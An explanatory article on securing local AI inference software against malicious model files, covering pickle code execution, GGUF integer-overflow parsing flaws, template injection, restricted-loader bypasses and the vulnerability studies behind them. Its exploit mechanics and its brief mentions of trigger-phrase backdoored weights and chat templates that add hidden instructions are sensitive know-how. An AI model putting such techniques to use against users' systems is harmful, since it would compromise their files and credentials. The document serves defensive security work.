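# Isolating model loading from privileged components in local AI software

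## Model files, local inference software and privilege

Local AI software runs a trained model on the user's own computer, so prompts and answers do not have to go to a company's servers. People use it for privacy or cost, and sometimes because a regulation forbids sending their data to outsiders. The user downloads the model, usually from a public website where anyone can publish one, and a program on the computer loads it to answer questions. That program may therefore have access to the user's documents while opening a large, complicated file from a stranger. If the file exploits a bug in the program, the file's author can take control of the program. Isolating model loading means dividing the software so that the part that reads the model file cannot change protected files, run commands or read secrets. Only small components that never interpret the model file's contents can do those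 things.

### What a model file contains

A model file is a file, or set of files, that holds a trained model. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. A model with seven billion weights takes up fourteen gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight. Publishers often shrink model files by quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up roughly three and a half gigabytes.

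The parts of a model file other than the weights are small, but they matter more for security. One example is GGUF, the file format of the widely used inference program llama.cpp. GGUF stores weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. According to the format's specification, *gguf.md* from ggml (the numerical library underneath llama.cpp), a file starts with a header that contains a format marker, a version number, a count of tensors and a count of metadata entries. The metadata entries come next, each with a name, a type and a value, followed by a directory that lists every tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file. The weights come last. Every text string begins with its length, and every list begins with its number of elements. A program that reads GGUF therefore uses numbers in the file to determine how many items to expect and how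 much memory to reserve for them.

The metadata includes details of the network, such as its number of layers, and the vocabulary for cutting text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with. It usually also includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Asbjørn Olling, in NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, notes that templates use Jinja2, a language with loops, conditionals and assignments. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and an application has to run it each time the conversation gains a message.

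GGUF stores a model's weights and settings in one file. A Safetensors repository keeps the settings in several files separate from the weights. Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can call arbitrary functions when a program reads the file.

### From download to first answer

The user first imports a model, either by asking a tool to fetch it by name from an online registry or by pointing the tool at files already on disk. In Ollama, a popular program for managing and running local models, the user specifies the weights in a short recipe file and then registers the model with one command.

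The model may next need to be converted, unless somebody did this before publication. Developers mostly build models in PyTorch or a similar framework, so someone has to translate the result into GGUF and, if they want a smaller file, quantize it. At present, Ollama leaves quantizing GGUF files to a separate tool, such as llama.cpp's own. A converter is just as exposed as an inference program because it has to read and interpret the file in much the same way. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) cites a 2026 memory flaw in Ollama's quantization code. A design that isolates inference but not the converter is still exposed to flaws of this kind.

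Loading a model means reading its file, interpreting the contents and building the model in memory. *LIMA*, a study of security flaws in local inference software by Sen, Longoria and Liu, breaks this process into steps. The program parses the header, metadata and tensor directory, then calculates how much memory the tensors need and allocates it. Next, it sets up its working structures and either copies the weights in or maps them, which makes the file on disk appear as part of memory. The arithmetic in these steps relies on numbers from the file. A malicious file can do harm during loading, before the user enters a prompt.

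Inference means running the loaded model on an input to produce an output. The program applies the chat template, converts the text to tokens, passes them through the model's layers and obtains a probability for each possible next token. It picks a token, then makes another pass over billions of weights to get the next one. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) notes that reading the weights from memory often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. The process that runs inference therefore needs fast access to all the weights and, in many cases, to a graphics processor (GPU). These needs limit how tightly a designer can isolate the process.

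### The layers of a local installation

The inference engine loads the model and computes the tokens. The most common engine, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory by hand. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) name Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the products that use it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) finds llama.cpp at the core of almost every local tool, though some use other engines, such as vLLM. A flaw in llama.cpp's loader can therefore affect many products.

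The software above the engine fetches models, stores them and accepts requests. It may be a desktop application or a daemon, a background service that often runs with more rights than the user's ordinary programs. Ollama's Linux installation page, *Linux*, recommends a daemon that starts with the machine, runs under its own account and restarts three seconds after any exit. Other programs send it requests through a local network port. According to *OllamaDrama* (2026), the interface that answers prompts also downloads, creates, copies and deletes models. A task that only needs to read a model therefore shares a service with tasks that write to disk.

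The graphics driver is the layer below the engine and passes computations to the GPU. The hardware vendor supplies the driver, and part of it runs inside the core of the operating system.

An agent may run on top of the inference software. It is a program that lets the model's output edit files or run commands. The model outputs text in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, and the agent parses the text and calls the function. Such an agent contains a privileged write path, which is any code that can change protected files or settings, install software or run commands. Automatic updaters also contain one.

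### Processes, accounts and the kernel

A flaw in one layer can endanger the others, depending on how the operating system separates them. A process is a running program together with its memory. Each process has its own address space, the set of memory addresses it can use, and cannot access another's unless the operating system allows it. All code within a process shares one address space, so if a library that parses model files runs in the same process as the code that saves the user's documents, an attacker who controls the library controls both.

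The kernel is the core of the operating system, the program that manages memory and hardware for all the others. Saltzer and Schroeder described this arrangement in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, using a simple machine. A hardware register holds the start and length of the memory that the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. Only the supervisor, which runs with a special bit switched on, may change the register. Ordinary programs can switch the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point.

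Modern kernels do the job of that supervisor with far more elaborate hardware, and the instruction is now the system call, a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. An attacker inside a process can compute anything in its memory, but to affect the disk, the network or another program, they nearly always need a system call, which the kernel can refuse.

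On an ordinary desktop, the kernel mostly decides which files a process may open based on the user account it runs under, normally that of the person who started it. A calculator therefore has the same access to a tax return as the spreadsheet program that created it. When the kernel opens a file, it returns a file descriptor, a handle to that open file. One process can pass the handle to another, which can then read that file without needing access to the rest of the file system. This is convenient for a program that mainly needs one very large file.

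### Least privilege, privilege separation and sandboxes

Least privilege is the principle that each component should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question about misuse comes up. They offered this and their other design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a program that breaks one deserves a closer look but may still be acceptable.

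Privilege separation applies the rule inside a program. The developer splits the program into processes so that the code most exposed to attack has the fewest rights, as in the remote-login program OpenSSH. In local AI software, the exposed part is the model process, which loads the model file and runs inference. A trusted process called the broker starts the model process and performs a fixed set of operations for it after checking each request. The broker should be small because errors in protection code rarely show up in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that people have to find them by reading the code line by line, which is only practical for a short program.

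Splitting the application into separate processes achieves little by itself. Two processes under the same account can open the same files, so an attacker who controls the model process can still reach the user's documents. The developer also has to take rights away with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can read, write or contact. These restrictions are enforced from outside the program's own code because an attacker who controls a program can skip any check inside it. If the application is not split, the sandbox has to let the whole application save documents, so an attacker who takes it over can write to them too.

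llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises users to always run untrusted models in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, and the project does not count the dangers covered by that advice as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Someone who installs a chat application that includes llama.cpp will probably never see the policy, so in practice the job of isolating models falls to the application's developer.

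### The threat model

The attacker controls every byte of the model file, including the weights, the template, and the counts and lengths in the header. They upload it to a public model repository such as Hugging Face or share it in a forum, and the user downloads and loads it willingly. A common defence, a dialog box that asks whether to open the file, doesn't help because the user will answer yes. Sen and colleagues use essentially the same threat model, but also assume that the attacker has no earlier foothold on the machine.

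A cautious designer also assumes that the attacker controls the model process from the moment it reads a malicious file. This is pessimistic, since many malformed files would only crash the loader, but past vulnerabilities give reason for it. Sen and colleagues collected 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, and classed 42% of them as flaws that an untrusted model file can trigger.

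Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and denial of use, and the same categories apply here. Release covers the user's files and credentials, such as the passwords, keys and login tokens that open accounts elsewhere. On a shared machine it also covers other users' prompts, because one daemon may handle everybody's. Modification covers the user's files, and system settings if the process has the rights to change them. It also covers persistence, where the attacker sets their own code to run after a restart, so that deleting the model no longer removes the attacker. Denial of use is usually the mildest outcome, since the program crashes and the user deletes the file.

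### Hijacked programs and harmful output

A malicious model can also do harm while the program that runs it works correctly. Someone may have trained the weights so that the model writes insecure code, or recommends a fraudulent website whenever a certain phrase appears. The damage comes when a person or an agent acts on that output. Hijacking is different because the file makes the loading program itself do something its developers never intended. Testing the model's behaviour can't rule this out, since a model that passes every test can still have a false length in its file header.

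A sandbox around the model process can stop an attacker who hijacks that process from deleting files. It can't stop a model whose output leads an agent to delete them, because the agent is allowed to delete files and is working as designed. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* treats these as separate problems. It requires models that process untrustworthy complex data to run in a sandbox, because their code is typically in memory-unsafe languages. It also requires developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and to treat that output as untrustworthy.

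OSV's *PYSEC 2026 392*, a vulnerability record, describes how a chat template in a GGUF model file could run code through llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp. A template can also add a hidden instruction to every conversation, and the program handles this as ordinary template use.

The two dangers overlap where the model process passes text to the rest of the application. An attacker who has taken over that process can send any text, including a well-formed request to run a command. This adds little risk for an agent that already distrusts model output, but an agent that relies on the model's training to prevent harmful requests loses its only protection.

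### A note-taking application with one process

Suppose a note-taking application has a button that summarizes the current note. Its developer has built llama.cpp into the program, so the editor, the synchronization code and the model loader all run in one process under the user's account. The user sees a model recommended on a forum, downloads the GGUF file and selects it in the settings. A false length in the metadata causes the loader to write past the end of a block of memory, and the attacker's code begins to run. The window may look entirely normal. The attacker now holds:

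- every note, with the power to alter or delete it;
- the token that logs the application in to its synchronization server, and through it the copies stored there;
- on a typical Windows or Linux desktop, most other files that the user can open, such as documents, browser data and keys for remote login;
- a network connection through which to send all this out;
- the right to start other programs, and to add one to those that run at every login.

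Tokarev and Itach describe a comparable takeover of an Android application that used llama.cpp's sample code, though they exploited a timing error between two threads rather than loading a malicious file. Their code ran with the application's privileges, which they say is enough to read its private files, steal its stored credentials and use its network access. Android's built-in restrictions blocked the usual next step, running a system command, but the desktop note-taking application has no such restrictions.

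The attacker still cannot reach other people's private files or protected system settings, which need rights that the user's account lacks. To get those rights, the attacker would have to find a second flaw, perhaps in the kernel or the graphics driver, or trick the user into typing an administrator's password. If the developer had put the loader in a daemon with administrator's rights, the attacker would have had those rights from the start. The loader needed only one file to read, enough memory to hold it, the text of a note, and a way to return the summary, which is far less than the access the attacker gained through it.

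## How loading a model file can run an attacker's code

The attacker in the note-taking example needed a bug in the loader. With some model formats, an attacker needs no bug, because reading the file runs code by design. GGUF and similar formats hold numbers and text, so an attacker needs a programming mistake, typically a count or length that the loader uses without checking. Chat templates are also programs, although they should only be able to produce text.

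### Pickle files

A Python program keeps a trained model as nested objects, with a network containing layers and the layers containing arrays of weights. Python's pickle module writes these objects to disk and rebuilds them later. The file is a list of instructions for building the objects, and Python includes a small interpreter that carries them out in order.

The interpreter keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from at the top. Most instructions are harmless, such as putting a number on the stack or gathering the top few values into a list. The danger comes from two instructions used together. One imports a module by name and puts a named item from it on the stack. The other takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. To restore the fraction 3/4, for instance, the interpreter imports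 Python's fraction class, which the pickle file specifies by name, and calls it with the numbers 3 and 4.

Python lets each class define how to restore its objects through a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Saving an object with pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and loading the file calls the function. Pickle can't limit these calls to a fixed list of functions without breaking its purpose, since any library may define new kinds of objects. It looks up a function that runs a system command the same way it looks up one that builds an array, by its name in an installed module. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs a system command when someone loads it.

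The call runs while the interpreter is still reading the file, before the loading program has an object to inspect, so checking the finished model is too late to prevent it. The same file can then build a model that works normally. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on malicious pickle models that stole credentials or opened a remote-control connection to the attacker.

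PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, uses pickle. Sen and colleagues list two vulnerabilities in vLLM that come from loading weights this way, one of which bypassed the restricted loader that PyTorch offers as a defence. They list seven more in the channels that vLLM's processes use to exchange data. vLLM pickled those messages too, so anyone who could reach such a channel over the network could run code. A developer who splits an application into processes and passes pickled objects between them makes the same mistake.

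### Python code in model repositories

A settings file can describe a network made of standard parts. But researchers who invent a new part, such as a different way of encoding word positions, have to publish its code with the weights so that users don't have to write it themselves. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many Python programs use to load models, can download and run that code if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The library imports Python files from the repository, and they run with all the rights of the user's process. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection, has a similar option.

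An attacker needs only a user who sets the option, not a flaw in the library. Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways to get harmful code to that user. The attacker can copy a popular model, add the code and publish the copy as an improved version. They can hijack a trusted maintainer's account. They can also change the files on the way to the user or in the local cache, in which case inspecting the original repository reveals nothing.

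The same study measured how common custom code is on five platforms.

| Platform | With custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.74% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.20% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.65% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

These add up to 46,097 repositories, which Siddiq and colleagues report as around 45,000. This is an upper estimate of how many repositories can run code at load, and it gives little indication of how many do so on users' machines. The researchers counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or contained a file with one of several names, including `__init__.py`, which is common in ordinary Python projects. When they traced which files the loading process could reach, they found 67,009 of 128,487 Python files, or about half. On Hugging Face, the code still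 runs only if the user sets the option.

Most of this code is probably benign. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were assert statements, which carry little risk. A second tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, most often for loading saved objects unsafely, mainly with pickle. A user who reads and approves a repository's Python files may therefore still be exposed to a pickle file that those files open.

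Applications built on llama.cpp don't run a repository's Python files. But a converter that loads the original model through transformers does run them if it sets the option that allows this, so a GGUF user can still run an attacker's code while converting a model.

### False numbers in a GGUF file

A loader written in C or C++ can run an attacker's code if it uses a false number from a GGUF file without checking it, even though the format has no instruction for calling a function.

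The loader starts with the header and multiplies each count in it by the size of one record to calculate how much memory the records need. Sen and colleagues cite a 2024 vulnerability in llama.cpp, since patched, in which a false count of metadata entries made the loader write past the end of the memory it had allocated.

The loader has to compare each length in the metadata with the number of bytes left in the file, and reject values no real model would need. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), the result of an automated code audit by an AI agent, lists the limits in llama.cpp's parser in May 2026. The parser accepted strings of up to one gibibyte and lists of up to about a billion elements, with some checks against the remaining bytes. The advisory's most serious claim concerns the alignment value, which sets the boundaries where tensor data may start and had no upper limit. A very large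 value moves the reading position past the end of the file. That alone should make the next read fail and leave memory intact, so the "critical" rating may be too high. The advisory also gives no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.

The C++ parser rejects any tensor listed in the tensor directory with more than four dimensions. According to Openwall, the project's Python reader had no such check, so a false number of dimensions could exhaust the computer's memory.

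The loader next calculates how many bytes each tensor needs. It multiplies the dimensions together and then multiplies by the size of one element. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 elements at 4 bytes each needs 67,108,864 bytes, or 64 mebibytes. Suppose instead that the dimensions in the file are 2^31 and 2^31. The tensor then has 2^62 elements, and at 4 bytes each it needs

2^62 × 4 = 2^64 bytes,

which is about 18 exabytes. An unsigned 64-bit integer can hold values from 0 to 2^64 − 1. When a product is larger, the processor keeps only its lowest 64 bits, which is the remainder after dividing by 2^64. Here the remainder is 0. C++ treats this as normal arithmetic for unsigned numbers and reports no error, so the loader reserves almost nothing for the largest tensor anyone has ever described. A check that the tensor fits inside the file passes as well, since zero bytes fit anywhere.

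An attacker can get past a loader that rejects a size of zero by choosing dimensions whose size overflows to a plausible value. With 2^62 + 2^20 4-byte elements, the true size is 2^64 + 2^22 bytes, but the stored size is 2^22 bytes, or 4 mebibytes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in llama.cpp with this effect, in which a size function returned about 4 megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes. The llama.cpp developers fixed it in build b7824.

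The loader reserves a block on the heap, the region for memory that a program requests while running. Later code can write past the end of this block because it takes the tensor's length from the dimensions or reads in however much data the file supplies. The neighbouring blocks belong to other parts of the program, and some contain addresses of functions that the program will call later. If the attacker's bytes replace one of those addresses, the next call that uses it jumps to an address the attacker chose.

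INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes an overflow in llama.cpp's main GGUF parsing function that made it allocate too small a block of memory, so the next read wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the block. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) had recorded an earlier integer overflow in the same function in July 2025, but the developers' fix missed some of the calculations. The second fix came in build b8146.

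Before multiplying a by b, the loader should test whether a is larger than (2^64 − 1) / b, and stop if it is. This check is simple, but a loader contains many multiplications, additions and conversions between number types, and one unchecked calculation can be enough for an attack.

Corrupting a program's memory doesn't always give an attacker control of it. Modern operating systems load a program's code at a different random address each time, so an attacker who wants to redirect a call usually has to learn an address first, often through a second flaw. Many malformed files will only crash the program. The records for these flaws therefore list code execution as potential, and a count of memory errors overstates the number of working attacks.

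### Why Go programs usually crash instead

Ollama and LocalAI do part of their GGUF parsing in Go, which checks every array access while the program runs. If an index is out of range, Go raises a panic, which normally ends the program. C++ does not check writes through a plain pointer, so an out-of-range write overwrites whatever is at that address.

Sen and colleagues found an example in Ollama 0.17.0. The parser reads a string's length as an unsigned 64-bit number, then converts it to Go's ordinary signed type, which uses the highest bit for the sign. A length of 2^63 therefore becomes −2^63. The parser then checks whether the length is larger than its buffer, and a negative length always passes. When the parser tries to take a piece of the buffer with that length, Go raises an error and the server stops. llama.cpp had related mix-ups between signed and unsigned numbers in the code that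 reads a model's vocabulary, but it is written in C++, which doesn't have this built-in check.

Go doesn't prevent a program from trying to allocate too much memory. When Sen and colleagues gave LocalAI a file with a metadata entry count of more than four billion, LocalAI's parsing library tried to reserve space for all the entries, and Linux killed the process. This is a nuisance for someone alone at a desktop, but on a shared server it stops the service for everybody.

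Writing an application in Go doesn't make it safe. Go's checks cover only Go code, and an application that reads the metadata in Go may still pass the weights to a C++ engine. The checks also don't guarantee that memory stays private, as Cyera's earlier report of a memory leak in Ollama shows.

### Templates without restrictions

A chat template needs only the messages, a few settings, and ways to loop over them and join text. Whether it can do more depends on the program that runs it. The Jinja2 template language has no command for opening files or starting programs, but Jinja2 is a Python library, and a template can read the attributes of any Python object passed to it. Even a plain string has a link to its class, which has links to other classes, and a template can follow these links to functions that do these things.

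Jinja2 also has a restricted mode that blocks those attributes. llama-cpp-python originally rendered templates from model files without this mode, which caused the flaw mentioned earlier. Its developers fixed the flaw by turning the mode on. Sen and colleagues recommend the same restriction for any component that interprets content from a model during loading.

The problem also occurs outside Python. LocalAI uses Go's own template language with Sprig, a library of extra functions, one of which returns environment variables. These are settings that a program inherits when it starts, and administrators often keep passwords and access keys in them. Sen and colleagues found that a template in a model's configuration could make the server include these values in its reply. Go's memory checks don't prevent this, because the program is making an ordinary call to a function that its developer made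 available.

Rendering a template in a restricted mode keeps it from accessing the computer directly, but the text it produces can still lead a model to output commands.

### Sixty vulnerabilities in four frameworks

Sen, Longoria and Liu (2026) presented the LIMA study on 11 August 2026 at WOOT, a workshop on attack techniques. It covers 60 vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database: 25 in vLLM, 15 each in llama.cpp and Ollama, and 5 in LocalAI. The researchers read the faulty code and the patches, independently assigned each case a cause, and settled disagreements by discussion. They reproduced 58 of the 60, writing their own test material where nobody had published any.

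Model files trigger 25 of the 60, which makes them the largest class. The study divides them into four kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Software | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption while parsing GGUF | 11 | llama.cpp | Crash, possibly the attacker's code |
| False metadata | 7 | Ollama | Crash or exhausted memory |
| Code inside model content | 3 | vLLM (2), llama-cpp-python (1) | The attacker's code |
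| Unsafe file handling during download or import | 4 | Ollama | Changed or deleted files, stolen login tokens |

The difference between the Ollama and llama.cpp rows matches the difference between their languages. Sen and colleagues trace the flaws in both to header values that the parser uses without validation. They note that the patches were usually tiny, often a single bounds check or a maximum size.

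The four file-handling flaws fit the label less well because they arise while Ollama fetches a model from a registry and stores it. In some cases, Ollama used an identifier from the registry as part of a file path without checking it, so a crafted identifier could point outside the model folder. This can happen without a loader interpreting any weights, and a sandbox around the model process would not stop it, because the downloader needs permission to write files. Without these four, model files account for 21 of the 60, or 35%.

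Most of the other 35 come from how these programs accept requests. Seventeen involve unchecked input to the programming interface, seven involve vLLM's pickled messages, and five involve network services that lack proper access control. The remaining six are leaks or mix-ups in shared caches and weaknesses in LocalAI's web pages. All these counts depend on where researchers looked and what they chose to publish, so vLLM's large share doesn't show that it is the least secure of the four. The counts also omit flaws that developers fixed without an announcement.

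Sen and colleagues also turned the patterns they had found into a scanner, LIMAScan, which sends malformed files and requests to a running framework and checks for crashes, error messages or leaked data. It ran 33 tests in about four minutes and found seven new flaws. The researchers class four of these as model-file flaws: two in Ollama, both caused by the signed-length mistake, and two in LocalAI. The scanner found three flaws in LocalAI in total: the memory exhaustion, the template that leaks environment variables, and a configuration field for external tools whose commands LocalAI runs without any check. The last is the most severe of the seven because it gives the attacker all the server's privileges.

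The other two new flaws are in llama.cpp and don't involve model files. Users can send llama.cpp a grammar or schema to fix the format of its output, and very deep nesting in either one made the parser call itself until it ran out of stack memory and crashed. The scanner found no new flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF parser, in a build from just after the second overflow fix. This is weak evidence that the GGUF parser is now sound, because there were only five tests on llama.cpp and the method mainly detects crashes.

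### Cyera's ten findings in llama.cpp

On 7 August 2026, Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera published ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. They looked at code that assumes an object still exists or a number is correct, even though another part of the program or an outsider can make that untrue. They examined three areas: the connection between Android apps and the native library, the handling of web requests by llama-server (llama.cpp's network server), and the metadata in GGUF files.

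Three of the ten flaws are in the sample code for Android. One is the timing error that gave the researchers control of an app. Another is a mismatch between the functions that reserve and release memory. The third, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70639* (2026), is a missing check that lets a corrupt or truncated model file crash the app but do nothing worse.

Anyone who can send requests to llama-server can exploit three more flaws. Two concern a feature that removes the model from memory after a period without requests. The server checks that the model is loaded and begins to process a request, but can then release the model while the request still needs its vocabulary. This is called a use-after-free, because the program keeps using memory it has released, which may now hold other data. NVD's *CVE-2026-43632 Detail* lists six request types with this fault. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058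 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) describes the third flaw, which is in the code that chooses the next token and lets a crafted request make the server read outside its memory.

A function that reserves memory for a batch of tokens contains the same arithmetic mistake as the GGUF example, an unchecked multiplication. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026) attributes this flaw to crafted parameters passed by the calling program.

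Two further flaws affect how llama.cpp restores saved sessions. A session file stores the program's working memory for a conversation, and it also contains counts and sizes. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), a malicious session file can overwrite memory, though the attacker first needs permission to write to the folder where the server keeps these files. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes a related flaw that writes memory addresses into the server's log, the kind of leak an attacker needs to defeat random placement in memory.

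Malicious model files thus play a minor part in these findings, even though GGUF metadata was one of the audited boundaries. The findings matter more for the threat model, because a later request or a saved session can still compromise a process that loaded a harmless model. The process's restrictions must therefore stay in place as long as it runs.

How serious the server flaws are depends on the setup. The use-after-free can happen only if the administrator has turned on the idle feature, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes that the attacker's request has to arrive in a narrow window while the server goes to sleep. VulnCheck's title for that record calls it remote code execution, but on the server Tokarev and Itach got only as far as making it read from an address they had chosen, in roughly one attempt in a hundred. They write that a full takeover would still require a way around address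 randomization and a convincing fake vocabulary object.

The flaws took a long time to fix. The researchers sent their first report to the project in July 2025. The maintainers closed several reports without a fix, and MITRE, which runs the CVE system, assigned no CVE numbers despite months of requests. VulnCheck, which can also issue them, reserved numbers in May 2026. The project's policy on untrusted models may explain why some reports were closed, but it can't explain the response to the server flaws, which attackers can exploit without a malicious model.

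On 1 June 2026, Tokarev and Itach checked build b9445 and found five of the ten flaws still unpatched, including both use-after-free bugs, the batch calculation error and the memory overwrite from saved sessions. The developers had fixed the address leak. They had also replaced the Android sample in December 2025, but the new version still lacks locking in its native code, so the researchers call the timing error partially patched. Apps that copied the old sample keep the flaw until their developers replace that code. Cyera has published its own patches for the five open flaws.

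The later records list no official fix for the server flaw. Red Hat (2026) still listed CVE-2026-43631 as new on 12 August, with no fixed version, but that entry tracks Red Hat's own handling, not llama.cpp's. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), updated two days later, refers users to Cyera's patches. The range in its title ends at b9060, the latest build when VulnCheck described the flaw, but the June check found the same flaw in b9445, so a newer build isn't necessarily safe. Tokarev and Itach advise leaving the idle feature off on any server that accepts untrusted requests until its operator has verified a fixed build.

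## What safe formats, restricted loaders and scanners leave open

Most defences against malicious model files act before the application opens the file or inside the code that reads it. A publisher can choose a format that stores no instructions, a library can refuse to call unexpected functions, and a website can scan what people upload. These measures do not always work, which is the main reason to divide an application into processes.

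### Safetensors

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), a Safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header, written in JSON (a text format for names and values), lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position. The rest of the file is weights. Nothing in this layout can specify a function for the loader to call. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the format is considered secure after independent audits.

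Safetensors and GGUF files hold only data, but their loaders still have to handle numbers from an untrusted source. False numbers in GGUF files could corrupt llama.cpp's memory. Hugging Face wrote its Safetensors parser in Rust, which checks array accesses, so a malicious file is unlikely to take over a program through that parser. But other programs can use different parsers, and after parsing, the weights go to an engine and a graphics driver, which usually contain a lot of C and C++.

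Safetensors files leave out the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, so a program loading an unusual design may still have to run Python files from the repository, and those files need to be trusted too. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, that using weights-only files in PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow still risks running an attacker's code if the architecture code comes from an unverified source.

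Some repositories contain a pickle file as well as a Safetensors one. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file of training settings.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They also checked doubtful files more strictly than the earlier study, which went by file extension. New models seem to be moving away from pickle while people keep downloading the old ones. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a PyTorch model and offers the result to the repository's owner, but Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignored these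 offers.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's `torch.load` has a `weights_only` option that limits what a pickle file can do. When the interpreter reaches an instruction that names a function or class to import, PyTorch checks the name against a short list of permitted ones, mostly those needed to rebuild tensors, and stops with an error if it isn't there. A file that tries to run a system command fails at this check. The option has been on by default since version 2.6.

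PyTorch's list of allowed functions is too short for many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models and could trace the functions used in 1,426 of them. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that PyTorch blocks. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Their models needed only 36 blocked functions in total, many of them from ordinary libraries such as NumPy.

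Users can add to the list of allowed functions, but they must work out for themselves which are safe. Some libraries turn the restriction off instead. The text-analysis library flair does this inside its own loading function, so someone who relies on PyTorch's default may not notice that it no longer applies.

Attackers could also get past the restriction when it was on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, that let a malicious file run code despite `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's documentation had called the option safe and recommended it, according to the abstract of a conference talk, InfoconDB's *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025).

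A second-hand summary of a related talk, Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), traces the problem to TorchScript, PyTorch's format for compiled models. PyTorch handled these files in a separate part of its code with more than 2,000 built-in operations, including two that could write and read files. If this account is right, the list of permitted functions did not cover that part of the code. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, but according to the summary, some projects that required an older PyTorch version stayed exposed long afterwards.

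Ji'an Zhou, who had found that flaw, later found another in the restricted interpreter itself. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the interpreter let instructions meant for dictionaries act on other kinds of objects. It also didn't check the number of elements a file declared against the data present. A malicious file could use these mistakes to corrupt memory without importing a forbidden function.

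The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation of the PyTorch flaw CVE-2026-24747 in January 2026 but rated its possible technical impact as total (MITRE, *CVE-2026-24747*, 2026). PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in Debian 12 and 13 as vulnerable.

### Keras's safe mode

Keras, another machine-learning framework, describes a model's layers in a JSON file. A Lambda layer can contain arbitrary Python code. The `safe_mode` option, on by default, stops Keras from loading that code.

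Digregorio and colleagues read the documentation of five frameworks and five model-sharing sites to see what protection each one offered. They then examined the source code of Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, because both promised security while still restoring a complete model. They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each project, that let a model file run an attacker's code.

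In the first Keras flaw, the JSON file could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras would call it while building the model. The developers responded in version 3.9 by limiting imports to trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. The researchers got around this with functions inside those modules, including one that turns safe mode off. The third flaw was that Keras ignored the `safe_mode` setting for files in the older HDF5 format and gave no warning.

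Skops asks the user to approve any unfamiliar object types before it loads a file. In two flaws, it checked one part of the file and acted on another, so the user could approve a harmless type while the file used something dangerous. In a third, the code that writes a model's description page silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't a ZIP archive.

The developers have since fixed all six flaws. Google's security team declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability and told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. It had written to them earlier that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras team still fixed the HDF5 problem in version 3.11.3.

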